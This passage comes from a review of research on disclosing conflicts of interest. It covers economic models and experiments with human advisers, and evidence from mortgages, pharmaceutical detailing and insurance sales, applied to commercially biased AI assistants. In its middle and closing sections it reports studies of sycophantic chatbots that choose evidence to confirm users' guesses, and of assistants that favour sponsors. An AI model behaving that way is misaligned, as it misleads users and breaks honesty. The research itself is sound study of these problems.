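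This can happen in the insurance example. Suppose the customer knows that the assistant's objective favours an amount $10,000 away from the right one, but not in which direction. The assistant might earn more from the policy, or from something else she would buy with the money. If the two are equally likely, the biases cancel out on average, so she accepts its figure. The assistant can then get the amount its objective favours by recommending it, and gains nothing by exaggerating further. Except near the ends of the scale, her amount is $10,000 too high or too low, and her typical error is about $9,300. If a rule makes the assistant reveal the direction, she starts to correct for it, and the assistant has a reason to exaggerate again. At best, it can once more tell her only "low" or "high", which raises her typical error to $17,600 and leaves the assistant worse off too.

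The result holds only under certain conditions. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, Li and Liu (2022) say it holds when the person advised does not know the direction of the bias and the bias is not too large. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that she must mind large errors enough compared with small ones. Li and Madarász explain that if all the possible biases point the same way, hiding them still lets the more biased adviser communicate more precisely, but the less biased adviser loses that benefit. The car buyer who subtracts 5 from an honest estimate is a similar case.

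Many commercial conflicts in AI do not meet these conditions. A shopper can guess that a store's assistant is biased toward getting her to spend more, so she isn't uncertain about the direction of the bias even when the assistant doesn't disclose commissions. The theory fits better when any of a dozen airlines might be paying a travel assistant. But the bias must also be small, and it was not in many of the booking assistants that Wu and colleagues tested. This result is therefore not a general argument for keeping sponsorship secret.

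The case for disclosure is stronger when the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. Li and Liu study this situation using the example of a homeowner who asks a salesperson whether to lease or buy solar panels. The salesperson may not know the answer, or he may keep quiet because sharing it would hurt his commission. Once the homeowner knows which option he favours, she can treat his silence as a bad sign for that option, which puts pressure on him to speak. But if he is silent because he does not know, her suspicion pushes her away from a sensible choice.

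Li and Liu find that disclosure hurts the homeowner when the bias is small and the adviser is unlikely to be informed, and helps her otherwise. The threshold for "unlikely" depends heavily on the bias. If all states are equally likely and the bias could go either way, their equations imply that disclosure helps only when the adviser is informed more than about 76% of the time for a bias of 0.2, or nearly 99% for a bias of 0.1. Disclosure always helps if the adviser is always informed. A booking assistant that has just fetched two fares is close to that case, because it has the prices and the customer can check them. If she knows which airline pays, she has good reason to be suspicious when the assistant praises that airline's flight and leaves out the fare.

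### Evidence chosen to agree with the user

Sycophancy is harder for a user to correct for than a sponsor's influence because its direction depends on what she has just said. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analysed how it affects a user who reasons perfectly but assumes that the chatbot gives her a fair sample of the evidence.

A user forms a hypothesis and tells the chatbot, which replies with examples generated as though the hypothesis were true. The examples fit, so she becomes more confident, but she would have received the same kind of support for any other hypothesis. Batista and Griffiths prove that, across many such users, the probability of holding each hypothesis is the same after the exchange as before it, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

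In a test of this, 557 people tried a version of a classic puzzle. They saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people's first guesses in such puzzles are too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received a new sequence from GPT-5.1. A sequence such as 8, 10, 12 fits both the narrow guess and the true rule, so it can't reveal the mistake.

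With the chatbot's default behaviour, only 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. When the chatbot presented random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to confirm people's guesses, the results were close to the default, with 8.4% finding the rule. The puzzle is abstract and little was at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people's beliefs about their health or marriages.

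Nobody told the participants how the chatbot chose its examples, so the experiment does not test disclosure, but the mathematics indicates what disclosure could do. A user who knew that the examples depended only on her own guess would give them no weight, so her confidence would not change. This would protect her from false certainty, but she would still not have seen the sequences that could have corrected her, and would have to ask for them or find them elsewhere.

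In practice she would also be unsure how much the chatbot was flattering her. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who knows that a chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to infer how sycophantic it is while learning about the world. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This happened much less often than it did to a user who suspected nothing, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, it still happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became so obvious that the user learned to ignore it.

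The researchers then restricted the chatbot to true statements, so that it could flatter only by choosing which facts to mention. This helped the unsuspecting user, but for the user who knew about sycophancy, the truthful chatbot was more misleading than the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

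## Disclosure by human advisers: what the experiments found

The users in these models correct for a known bias as well as possible. Real people may correct badly or not at all, and a real adviser may behave differently once the other person knows about his bias. Since 2005, researchers have tested both possibilities, often by pairing an adviser who knows a figure with someone who has to guess it, and paying the adviser to push the guess upwards.

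### Coin jars and house prices

Most later work builds on an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), and Cain's dissertation gives the full results. The participants were 147 Carnegie Mellon University students, who acted as either estimators or advisers. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, each worth between $10.01 and $27.06, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, an adviser wrote down a suggested value, which an estimator read before guessing.

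Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for guesses further off, and nothing for guesses off by more than $5. In one group, advisers were paid on the same scale. In the other two groups, advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimator overshot, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. In one of these two groups, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion told the estimator that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator's guess was. Estimators in the other group were not told how their advisers were paid.

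| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

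Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators subtracted only about $2.50 more from those suggestions, and that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Their guesses therefore ended up slightly higher, although the warning should have lowered them, and their errors grew. They earned about a fifth less than estimators who had no warning, while the advisers earned about a quarter more. The increases in exaggeration and error are statistically significant, but the differences in pay narrowly miss the usual threshold (p = 0.052 and p = 0.07).

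Estimators who received the disclosure guessed $18.14 on average, almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16, but their individual guesses were further off, some too high and others too low. Most people, including the unconflicted advisers, underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes moved estimators closer to the truth by accident, and discounting it moved them away. To allow for this, the researchers also scored guesses against what the unconflicted advisers privately thought the jars were worth. On that measure, disclosure raised the average error from $4.52 to $6.20 and cut the estimators' pay by a quarter.

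A second experiment, the main study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), avoided the problem by using house prices, which people estimated more accurately. In Cain's account, 261 people either advised on or estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Only the advisers saw the tax assessments and the prices of comparable houses. Each adviser was paired with the same estimator for all four houses, and the advisers who had to disclose wrote the disclosure by hand so that nobody would miss it.

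Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who disclosed their conflict suggested $255,000. The estimators noticed the warning this time and discounted the advice by significantly more, about $26,000 instead of $11,000. But the extra discount of about $14,000 did not offset the extra $19,000 of exaggeration. Estimators earned $1.37 per house when the conflict was undisclosed and $0.87 when it was disclosed. They earned $1.86 when there was no conflict, so removing the conflict would have raised their pay by about as much as disclosure lowered it.

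Disclosure's effect on advisers looks more robust than its effect on the people they advise. An atlas of replications lists only one replication of Cain and colleagues' 2011 work, from 2019. It reproduced the finding that advisers give more biased advice when they disclose, but found little or no sign that disclosure changed how much recipients discounted the advice or how accurate they were. This counts against disclosure as a remedy, because a warning that leaves recipients no more accurate has not protected them.

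### Why people correct too little

Part of the explanation is anchoring, which does not depend on the adviser. People's estimates drift towards whatever number they have just seen, even when they know the number is useless. Cain describes an experiment in which he and Moore tested whether a warning about someone's motives helps. They asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, which was then 281 million. Before answering, the students had to say whether the answer was above or below a suggested figure, which was always 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students were told that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or from one who wanted them to answer too low. Others were told that the number was random, or read a vague notice, of the kind companies use, that the source may have been trying to influence them one way or the other.

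Students who saw high suggestions gave answers about 0.7 standard deviations higher than those who saw low ones. None of the warnings made a significant difference. Students who knew the direction of the bias did no better than those who had read the vague notice. They could also win $100 by being accurate. Because the suggestions were fixed in advance, advisers' reactions to disclosure can't explain the result.

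*Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019) describes a study of experts, the scientists who review papers for journals. Learning that a paper's authors had a conflict of interest did not change the reviewers' recommendations or their ratings on seven other measures of quality. This is weaker evidence against disclosure than it seems, because reviewers can read the methods themselves and may have decided that the conflict had done no harm.

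Anchoring is one reason people fail to discount conflicted advice by the right amount. Another, Cain argues, is that most people misunderstand how a conflict leads to bad advice. Much bias is unintentional, but they picture a corrupt adviser who lies on purpose, so someone who trusts her doctor's honesty will see little reason to discount the doctor's advice.

### Why advisers exaggerate more

Advisers who disclose may give worse advice for two reasons. They may exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect (strategic exaggeration), or they may feel entitled to mislead someone they have warned (moral licence). The 2011 follow-up tested these separately, and *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises the results.

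The evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they thought a suspicious listener would reject an extreme figure. The researchers also acknowledge that strategic exaggeration doesn't make much sense for a purely selfish adviser. If a higher suggestion earns him more, he should have made it before disclosure, so something must have held him back, most likely his conscience.

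The evidence for moral licence was stronger. Participants judged it less unethical to give biased advice intended to mislead someone if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict of interest. But these judgements don't show how much moral licence contributed to the exaggeration in the coin-jar experiment.

In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), Rotella, Jung, Chinn and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on a broader kind of moral licence, in which people behave worse after behaving well. The overall effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, and the evidence for it was strong only in experiments where somebody was watching. They infer that licence has more to do with reputation than with self-image. The advisers in the coin-jar experiment were anonymous to their estimators, so if they are right, licence may account for less of the advisers' exaggeration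 than it first seemed.

Disclosure can also make advisers less biased. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, ran a series of studies with money at stake and found that disclosure raised bias in some settings and lowered it in others. The result depended on whether advisers thought the norm was to put clients first or to put themselves first, because disclosing a conflict reminded them of that norm. The students in the coin-jar experiment had no professional duty to be reminded of, so their results may exaggerate how badly a conscientious professional, such as a doctor, would respond.

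### Trusting the advice less and following it more

In these experiments, disclosure fails because people don't correct enough for the adviser's bias. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found a different problem, in which people know which choice is better but don't make it.

In the first of their six experiments, 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh took part in pairs. One person in each pair, the chooser, chose between two die-roll lotteries and could see every prize in both. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. The other person, the adviser, recommended a lottery and watched the chooser decide. Advisers with a conflict of interest got a die roll of their own only if the chooser took lottery B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this in writing on the form they gave the chooser, and the others had to keep quiet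 about it.

Most conflicted advisers recommended lottery B. When they did so without disclosing their interest, 53% of choosers took it, compared with 81% when they disclosed. Choosers who had read the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about turning him down. The researchers compare this to walking past a beggar. The disclosure is meant as a warning, but the chooser takes it as a request for help, and both she and the adviser know this.

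Larger prizes did not weaken the effect of disclosure on compliance. With a top prize of $50, compliance rose from 36% without disclosure to 82% with it. In another experiment, each lottery included a mystery prize that only the adviser knew about, which gave the chooser a real reason to listen to him. Disclosure raised compliance there from 64% to 87%.

The other three experiments tested ways to relieve the pressure. Choosers were less likely to follow bad advice when they learned of the conflict from their printed instructions rather than from the adviser. In the fourth experiment, 92% of choosers followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict himself. This fell to 72% when choosers learned of the conflict from the instructions and knew that the adviser was aware they had been told, and to 47% when they knew he was unaware of it. All these choosers had the same information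 about the conflict and trusted the advice about equally, so the differences seem to come from what refusing the advice would have signalled to the adviser.

Privacy also helped. In the fifth experiment, 88% of choosers took lottery B in front of an adviser who had disclosed. When they could change their minds after he left, the figure dropped to 50%. None of the choosers who had followed an adviser without a disclosure changed their minds. Among choosers who decided alone from the start, 59% took lottery B with disclosure and 15% without it. Disclosure therefore still had a large effect in private, perhaps because the adviser would learn the result a few days later from whether a gift voucher arrived.

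All of these measures reduce the harm disclosure does, without necessarily making it useful. In each of the four experiments with a no-disclosure group, more people followed the bad advice with disclosure than without it, although the gap was no longer significant once choosers had reconsidered in private. The design was unfavorable to disclosure, because choosers could see for themselves that lottery A was better. They had little to learn from the warning, so its main possible effect was to add pressure. A person who can't judge the options has more to gain from learning that her adviser has an interest in one of them.

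The advisers' own choices of prize are slight evidence for moral licence. When a chooser took lottery B, the adviser could roll for either set of prizes himself. In the first experiment, 62% of advisers who had disclosed their conflict of interest then picked the better lottery, compared with only 33% of those who had not, as if the latter were trying to persuade themselves that their advice had been sound. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

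### Patients

Patients are in a harder position than the choosers because they usually can't tell which treatment is better and may need the same doctor again. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which participants imagined being a patient, read about the patient's medical history and symptoms, and listened to a recording of a doctor who described two treatments and recommended the one that benefited him. Some participants also heard him say that he would gain financially if they chose it.

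People who heard the disclosure trusted the adviser less and were less inclined to consult him again. They also said they would feel more uncomfortable turning his recommendation down, because doing so might imply that he was corrupt. Without the disclosure, a patient's refusal to join a drug trial could be put down to caution. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports the same combination of lower trust and reluctance to refuse in three experiments with medical scenarios and a field experiment with money at stake. Non-financial conflicts had this effect too. A surgeon who admits that surgeons tend to favour surgery could therefore make it harder for a patient to choose anything else.

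The recorded doctor's advice was the same in both versions, and nothing in the scenario showed it was wrong. If he recommended the best treatment, the disclosure lost him the patient's trust for no benefit. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, call this possibility a blind spot in thinking about disclosure, where people tend to assume that the advice is bad.

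Asking people to imagine being ill is a poor substitute for studying actual patients. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment in which actual patients received information about their doctors' financial ties by post. This is close to the external disclosure that reduced pressure in the lottery experiments, since patients read the letter at home, away from the doctor. The letters informed patients, but the researchers concluded that disclosure can't be a cure-all if it is meant to help patients use the information in their decisions and allow for the doctor's bias. Whether the ties were presented as a risk or a benefit made no significant difference.

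### When disclosure helped

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, thought the coin-jar experiment left out two options that matter in finance, which are that investors can refuse to invest and can sometimes punish an adviser who misleads them. They included both in an experiment with 202 students.

Each investor had 100 points and chose how many to put into a risky asset. She also predicted a hidden number. If her prediction was within 10 of it, her investment doubled, and otherwise it halved. Her adviser knew that the number was between 26 and 50, so his honest best guess was 38. But he earned a bonus that rose with her prediction if she invested anything. In some sessions, the investor could also commit in advance to punishing bad advice. If she then lost money, she would pay 10 points, and an adviser whose figure was off by more than 10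 would lose 25.

With neither disclosure nor sanctions, the advice differed from the honest guess by 20 on average. Sanctions alone left the gap at 20, since an investor who does not know about a conflict has little reason to suspect the adviser. With disclosure alone the gap was 15, so disclosure did not make the advice worse, but the improvement could be chance. With both, the gap fell to 10. The investors' own errors also fell to 14 with both, compared with 22 or 23 in the other three groups, and 73% of their predictions were close enough to earn a reward, compared with between 32% and 43% in those groups.

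Investors did better because the advice improved, not because they got better at discounting it. They adjusted it by only 3 to 8 points, far too little in every group. Only 15% of investors who knew about the conflict chose to punish bad advice, but advisers behaved as though more of them might. The option not to invest probably mattered too. With disclosure and no sanctions, 22% of investors put nothing into the asset, compared with none without disclosure.

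In the experiments so far, advisers could not decline their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when they can. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised could see only a small corner of it. In the first experiment, advisers earned more from an overestimate and could not decline this incentive. Disclosure backfired, as it had with the coin jars, increasing the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92 and the overestimates from 14 to 100.

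In the second experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 if the other person's estimate was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The conflicted option was chosen by 63% of advisers when nobody would find out their choice, but by only 33% when they had to disclose it. The average exaggeration was 62 dots without disclosure and 8 with it, and the share of accurate estimates rose from 14% to 35%. Turning down the conflict cost advisers money on average, and most who did so gave an ethical reason.

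A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave similar results. The share who accepted the conflict was 39% without disclosure, 24% with voluntary disclosure and 16% with compulsory disclosure. When disclosure was voluntary, every adviser who had refused the conflict chose to say so. Recipients in this version could see when an adviser had declined to disclose, which a customer would not normally notice.

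This is the best experimental result for disclosure, and it came mainly from elimination. Most advisers gave up the interest that would have biased them, so their recipients did not have to work out a correction. Advisers who kept and disclosed the conflict still badly inflated their advice, by about 52 dots in the second experiment and 146 in the third.

Competition may have a similar effect. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, again used coin jars, with advisers who had an incentive to promote one jar but also a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers have to compete for clients. A reputation restrains an adviser only if clients eventually find out that he misled them. In the house-price experiment, the same pairs worked together for four rounds and learned some of the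 true prices along the way, but there was no sign that this helped the estimators.

A second adviser can help more directly. Loewenstein and colleagues report that when people in the 2011 follow-up received only one piece of conflicted advice, they took it more or less at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. When they also had advice from someone without a conflict, they gave the conflicted advice less weight. But this seemed to work only if both pieces of advice arrived together, each was accurately labeled, and the conflicted one was obviously biased.

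That last condition is close to a general objection in Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), which argues that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Church and Kuang's design is open to this objection because an adviser who knew that the number was at most 50 and wrote down 80 was certainly lying, and the fine for bad advice was automatic. A financial adviser whose recommended fund does badly can blame the market, and may sincerely believe that he gave good advice.

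The objection is less damaging to Sah and Loewenstein's result. Their advisers also knew the right answer, but this was true even in the first experiment, where disclosure backfired. The experiments differed in whether advisers could refuse the conflict, which they couldn't do in the first. Advisers in the lottery experiments could also tell when they were lying, and disclosure made things worse there too. So lying that is obvious to the adviser may be necessary for some of the favourable results, but it clearly isn't enough to produce them.

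### Which of these effects need a human adviser

Moral licence, one of the main reasons disclosure backfired with human advisers, may not apply to AI, because it requires an adviser who would otherwise feel guilty. A language model might imitate the behaviour because it learned from text by people who feel guilt, but there is no reason to assume that a notice about commissions would worsen its recommendations as it did the students'. If the notice appears on the screen but not in the text the model reads, it can't affect the model's recommendations at all.

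Anchoring and insufficient discounting happen in the person who receives the advice, so they should carry over to AI advisers. The students who guessed the population of the United States saw only a number and a warning about where it had come from, with no adviser present. A user of a shopping assistant is in roughly the same position.

Whether pressure to comply applies to AI assistants is less clear. The pressure depends on the user believing that a refusal would disappoint or insult somebody, and most people choosing a flight at home don't worry about that with a booking assistant. They also choose in private and have time to reconsider, two conditions that reduced the pressure in the lottery experiments. But the pressure depends on what the user feels, so an assistant that seems friendly enough might produce some of it even if it has no feelings to hurt.

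When the adviser is an AI model, the effects that made disclosure useful apply to the company that deploys it. A fine can deter the company but not the model, and the company can turn down a sponsor to avoid having to disclose one. But a company may not mind looking biased as much as the alumni in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment did, particularly if all its competitors carry the same notice.

AI providers can also engage in strategic exaggeration, and they do not have to guess how users will react, as a human adviser does. A company can measure how much less often people buy after seeing a sponsorship notice, then adjust the assistant until sales recover. Even without intending to exaggerate, it could produce the same effect by choosing between versions of the assistant based on revenue.

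## Disclosure rules and pay bans compared in real markets

An adviser in an experiment can usually change only the figure or option he recommends. In a market, he can also switch to a product the rule doesn't cover, his employer can find another way to pay him, and the customer can go elsewhere. Regulators have tried both disclosure and elimination in mortgages, medicine, and investment and insurance advice, and studies of these markets show some of those reactions.

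### Mortgages

An American can get a mortgage directly from a lender or through a broker, who arranges a loan from one of several lenders. Lenders used to pay a broker more if the borrower accepted a higher interest rate than the lender required. This payment, called a yield spread premium, did not necessarily hurt the borrower, because the broker could pass it on by charging lower fees. The concern was that brokers put people into expensive loans without the borrowers' knowledge and kept the money.

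In July 2002, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that brokers disclose the premium in the cost estimate they give borrowers. Direct lenders would not have had to disclose an equivalent, even if they charged the same and earned as much. Lacko and Pappalardo tested the proposal for the Federal Trade Commission on about 500 recent mortgage borrowers (*The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, 2004).

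Each person saw two pairs of hypothetical loans and said which loan in each pair was cheaper and which they would choose. The broker's loan cost less than the direct lender's in one pair and the same in the other. The forms did not say which loan came from a broker. Two groups saw only the costs, while three others also saw a disclosure of the premium on the broker's loan, with a different version for each group.

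When the broker's loan was cheaper, 85% of one group without the disclosure and 94% of the other chose it, compared with between 60% and 70% in the three groups with the disclosure. Between 16% and 27% of people who saw the disclosure chose the more expensive loan, compared with at most 3% of those who didn't. When the loans cost the same, nearly everyone without the disclosure noticed, but only about half of those with the disclosure did. Most people who wrongly thought one loan was cheaper picked the one with no premium.

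Nobody in this experiment exaggerated or pressured the borrower, so the disclosure did harm without any reaction from an adviser. It drew people's attention to what the broker earned and away from the total cost, which was on the same form. In the flight example's terms, the borrowers needed to know u, but the disclosure gave them a figure for r, which many seem to have mistaken for part of the price.

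However, the design left disclosure little chance to help. The broker's loan was never the more expensive one, so any suspicion of it was a mistake, and people who saw only the costs already chose well. A borrower whose broker had kept the premium would have had more reason to be suspicious. Lacko and Pappalardo also shortened the forms so that people would read the disclosure, so its effect would probably be smaller in a thick pile of real paperwork. They still favored disclosure, but recommended clearer information about loan costs instead of the broker's conflict, along with more encouragement to compare offers.

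The United States later chose elimination. The Federal Reserve Board (2010) announced rules on 16 August that barred brokers and loan officers from receiving pay based on a loan's interest rate or other terms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed finalizes ban on lender-paid bonuses for mortgage brokers* (2010), the Board's consumer tests had found that borrowers were generally unaware of the payments and of how they could affect a loan's total cost. Congress passed a matching ban in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending* (2010) notes that the statute makes an exception for pay based on the amount lent, so a broker may still earn more by arranging a bigger loan.

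The effects of these reforms on borrowers are less clear. Ambrose, Conklin and Lopez (2019), in *Preferential Treatment in Financial Contracts*, projected some of them from about 324,000 loans that a single subprime lender funded between 2003 and 2007, before the reforms. Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers paid higher broker fees than similar white borrowers, even when they used the same white broker. One of the reforms stopped brokers from collecting money from both the borrower and the lender on the same loan. But the fee gap also existed on loans where only one side paid the broker, so this reform alone was unlikely to close it.

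The Dodd-Frank Act also capped fees. Ambrose and colleagues estimated that the caps would have put more than 25% of Black and Hispanic borrowers who used white brokers at risk of not getting a loan, compared with about 16% of white borrowers. Some borrowers take more work to place with a lender, and a broker who can't charge for that work may turn them away. These figures are projections from the subprime boom, not counts of people who lost access to credit. They concern the fee caps rather than the ban on pay tied to loan terms.

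The ban has made pay less flexible. If a rival offers a borrower a better rate, her lender can't match it by cutting the loan officer's pay on that loan. In August 2026, a trade group for community lenders asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now oversees the rule, to allow such cuts (National Mortgage Professional, *CHLA Uses Trump Mortgage Order To Renew Push For LO Comp Reform*, 2026). The bureau's 2026 agenda lists loan officers' pay as a long-term action, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026).

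The most detailed case against banning commissions comes from Britain, where about half of households use a broker to get a mortgage. Robles-Garcia (2020), in *Competition and Incentives in Mortgage Markets*, analysed UK mortgages from 2015 and 2016. Brokers received an average of £140 from the borrower and £720 from the lender. When a lender raised a broker's commission by £100, its share of that broker's sales tended to rise by 2%.

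Her model assumes that a broker and a household choose the mortgage with the highest weighted average of their interests, which is the u + λr formula in another notation. She estimated that they split the gains almost equally, which would put λ close to 1.

The brokers nonetheless helped borrowers reach small, new lenders, which offered lower interest rates on average but had few branches. People who used a broker were 7 percentage points more likely to borrow from these lenders. Arranging these loans cost brokers more, and the small lenders paid higher commissions that helped cover the cost.

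When Robles-Garcia simulated a ban on commissions, mortgage brokers dropped 72% of their agreements with small lenders. Large banks faced less competition, prices rose, and consumer surplus (what households gain from their mortgages beyond what they pay) fell by 25%. Capping commissions at 0.4% of the loan instead left brokers enough money to keep dealing with small lenders, so prices fell by 5% and consumer surplus rose by at least 10%.

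The UK had not tried this ban on mortgages, so the result depends on the model, which cannot predict what brokers would charge borrowers once commissions stopped. In the main estimates, Robles-Garcia assumes that brokers would raise their fees enough to earn the same profit per sale, but competition between them might prevent that. The loss also depends on small lenders' loans being more work for a broker. An AI system that can handle any lender's forms with little extra work would have less need for a commission to cover it.

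The case for a cap may not apply to AI systems either, because many of the booking assistants that Wu and colleagues tested favoured a sponsor regardless of how much the sponsor paid.

### Drug companies and doctors

The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act requires public reporting of the payments that drug and device companies make to doctors and hospitals. A patient benefits directly only if she knows about the register, looks up her doctor and can tell whether a payment has affected her prescription. In their trial, Rose, Sah and colleagues mailed the information to patients so that they didn't have to search for it, and still concluded that disclosure could not be a cure-all.

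However, a public register might work even if patients don't use it. A doctor may turn down a payment that would embarrass him, as many advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's research turned down a conflict they would have had to disclose. If so, the effect should appear in what doctors prescribe.

*Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, offers some evidence from drug marketing. Organisations and areas that restricted sales representatives or regulated marketing, for instance with gift bans or disclosure policies, took up new medicines more slowly and used them less. One study that the reviewers rated as high quality found that gift restrictions had a larger effect than disclosure policies. This result favours elimination for weakening marketing's influence. But slower uptake is good for patients only when the new drug is no better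 than the old one, or not enough better to justify its price.

The best evidence on restrictions comes from American teaching hospitals. Between 2006 and 2012, some of them limited detailing, the industry's name for visits in which sales representatives promote drugs to doctors. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) covers 19 academic medical centres in five states. It compares 2,126 doctors at these centres with 24,593 similar doctors not subject to such limits, using more than 16 million prescriptions in eight drug classes.

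The researchers measured how each group's prescribing changed after the policies began and took the difference between the two changes. This removes any trend that affected both groups, such as a popular drug losing its patent. Before the policies, drugs that companies promoted through visits averaged 19.3% of the prescriptions in their class. The policies were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points in that share, about 9% of its starting level. The average share of drugs not promoted this way rose by 0.84 points from 14.2%.

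This is a modest effect. It was statistically significant in six of the eight drug classes, the exceptions being diabetes drugs and antipsychotics, and at only 9 of the 19 centres. The details of the policies seem to explain much of the variation. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that regulated gifts, restricted representatives' access to the building and had explicit means of enforcement, but at only one of the eight centres that lacked at least one of these measures.

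The centres chose their own policies, so those with strict rules may have differed in other ways, such as having doctors who were already sceptical of drug companies. Still, the contrast suggests that partial elimination may change little. A hospital that banned gifts but let representatives in, or restricted both without enforcing the rules, could claim to have acted on the conflict while its doctors prescribed much as before. Staff may also not know the rules. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institutions' conflict-of-interest policies.

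Larkin and colleagues measured prescriptions, not patients' health. Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley wrote in an editorial, quoted in Psychiatric News (2017), that such policies might lower what patients pay, but that it was risky to cut doctors off from company representatives without replacing the education about new drugs that the representatives provide. This objection resembles the one about British mortgage brokers, since in both cases the biased party also provides something useful. Hospitals can address it by paying for independent education, but they then take on an expense that drug companies used to cover.

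*Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a 2026 review, describes how companies combine personal visits to doctors with digital promotion. A rule about who may enter a hospital doesn't stop companies from messaging doctors on their phones. The review concludes that the personal relationship is still the main influence on what doctors intend to prescribe, so restricting visits at least addresses the stronger channel.

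### Insurance agents in India

Disclosure clearly affected agents in the Indian life insurance market, but customers gained nothing from it. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent trained people to pose as customers and recorded what the agents recommended.

The main choice was between term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings. In the 2013 version of the paper, Anagol and colleagues calculated that term insurance plus a savings account could give a customer more than six times as much value as a whole life policy. Anyone able to save was therefore better off with term insurance and a savings account, but agents earned far more from selling whole life. One agent asked a customer who wanted term insurance, "Are you planning on killing yourself?"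 In 60 pilot visits by customers who needed term insurance, agents gave the right advice only 9% of the time.

From 1 July 2010, India's insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commission on one type of policy, the unit-linked plan, which resembles whole life insurance but invests the savings in shares. Agents already had to disclose the plan's total charges, so the new rule added only how much of those charges went to the agent. This makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest from the effect of disclosing cost.

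The customers in this part of the study began by asking about unit-linked plans. Before the rule, agents recommended these plans in 80% to 90% of visits. Immediately afterwards, the rate fell to between 40% and 65%. Adjusted for the type of insurer, the meeting place and the person posing as the customer, the fall was 19 percentage points. Agents switched to whole life insurance, which also paid a high commission, but one they did not have to disclose. Recommendations of whole life insurance rose by 17 points, and agents were no more likely than before to recommend term insurance.

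The agents evidently disliked disclosing, since they changed their advice to avoid it. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, the same dislike helped, because advisers who gave up the conflict of interest then had a reason to be accurate. An Indian agent who stopped recommending the unit-linked plan, however, could still sell whole life policies. Half of the customers asked about commissions, but asking made no significant difference to what agents recommended.

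The comparison is imperfect because a larger share of the later visits were to agents of the state-owned insurer. Among agents of government insurers, recommendations of unit-linked plans still fell by 30%, but the fall among private insurers' agents was not statistically significant. Anagol and colleagues also note that a rule covering every policy might have worked differently, since agents could not have switched to policies with undisclosed commissions. Disclosure rules for AI assistants could leave a similar gap if they covered paid placements but not the provider's own products.

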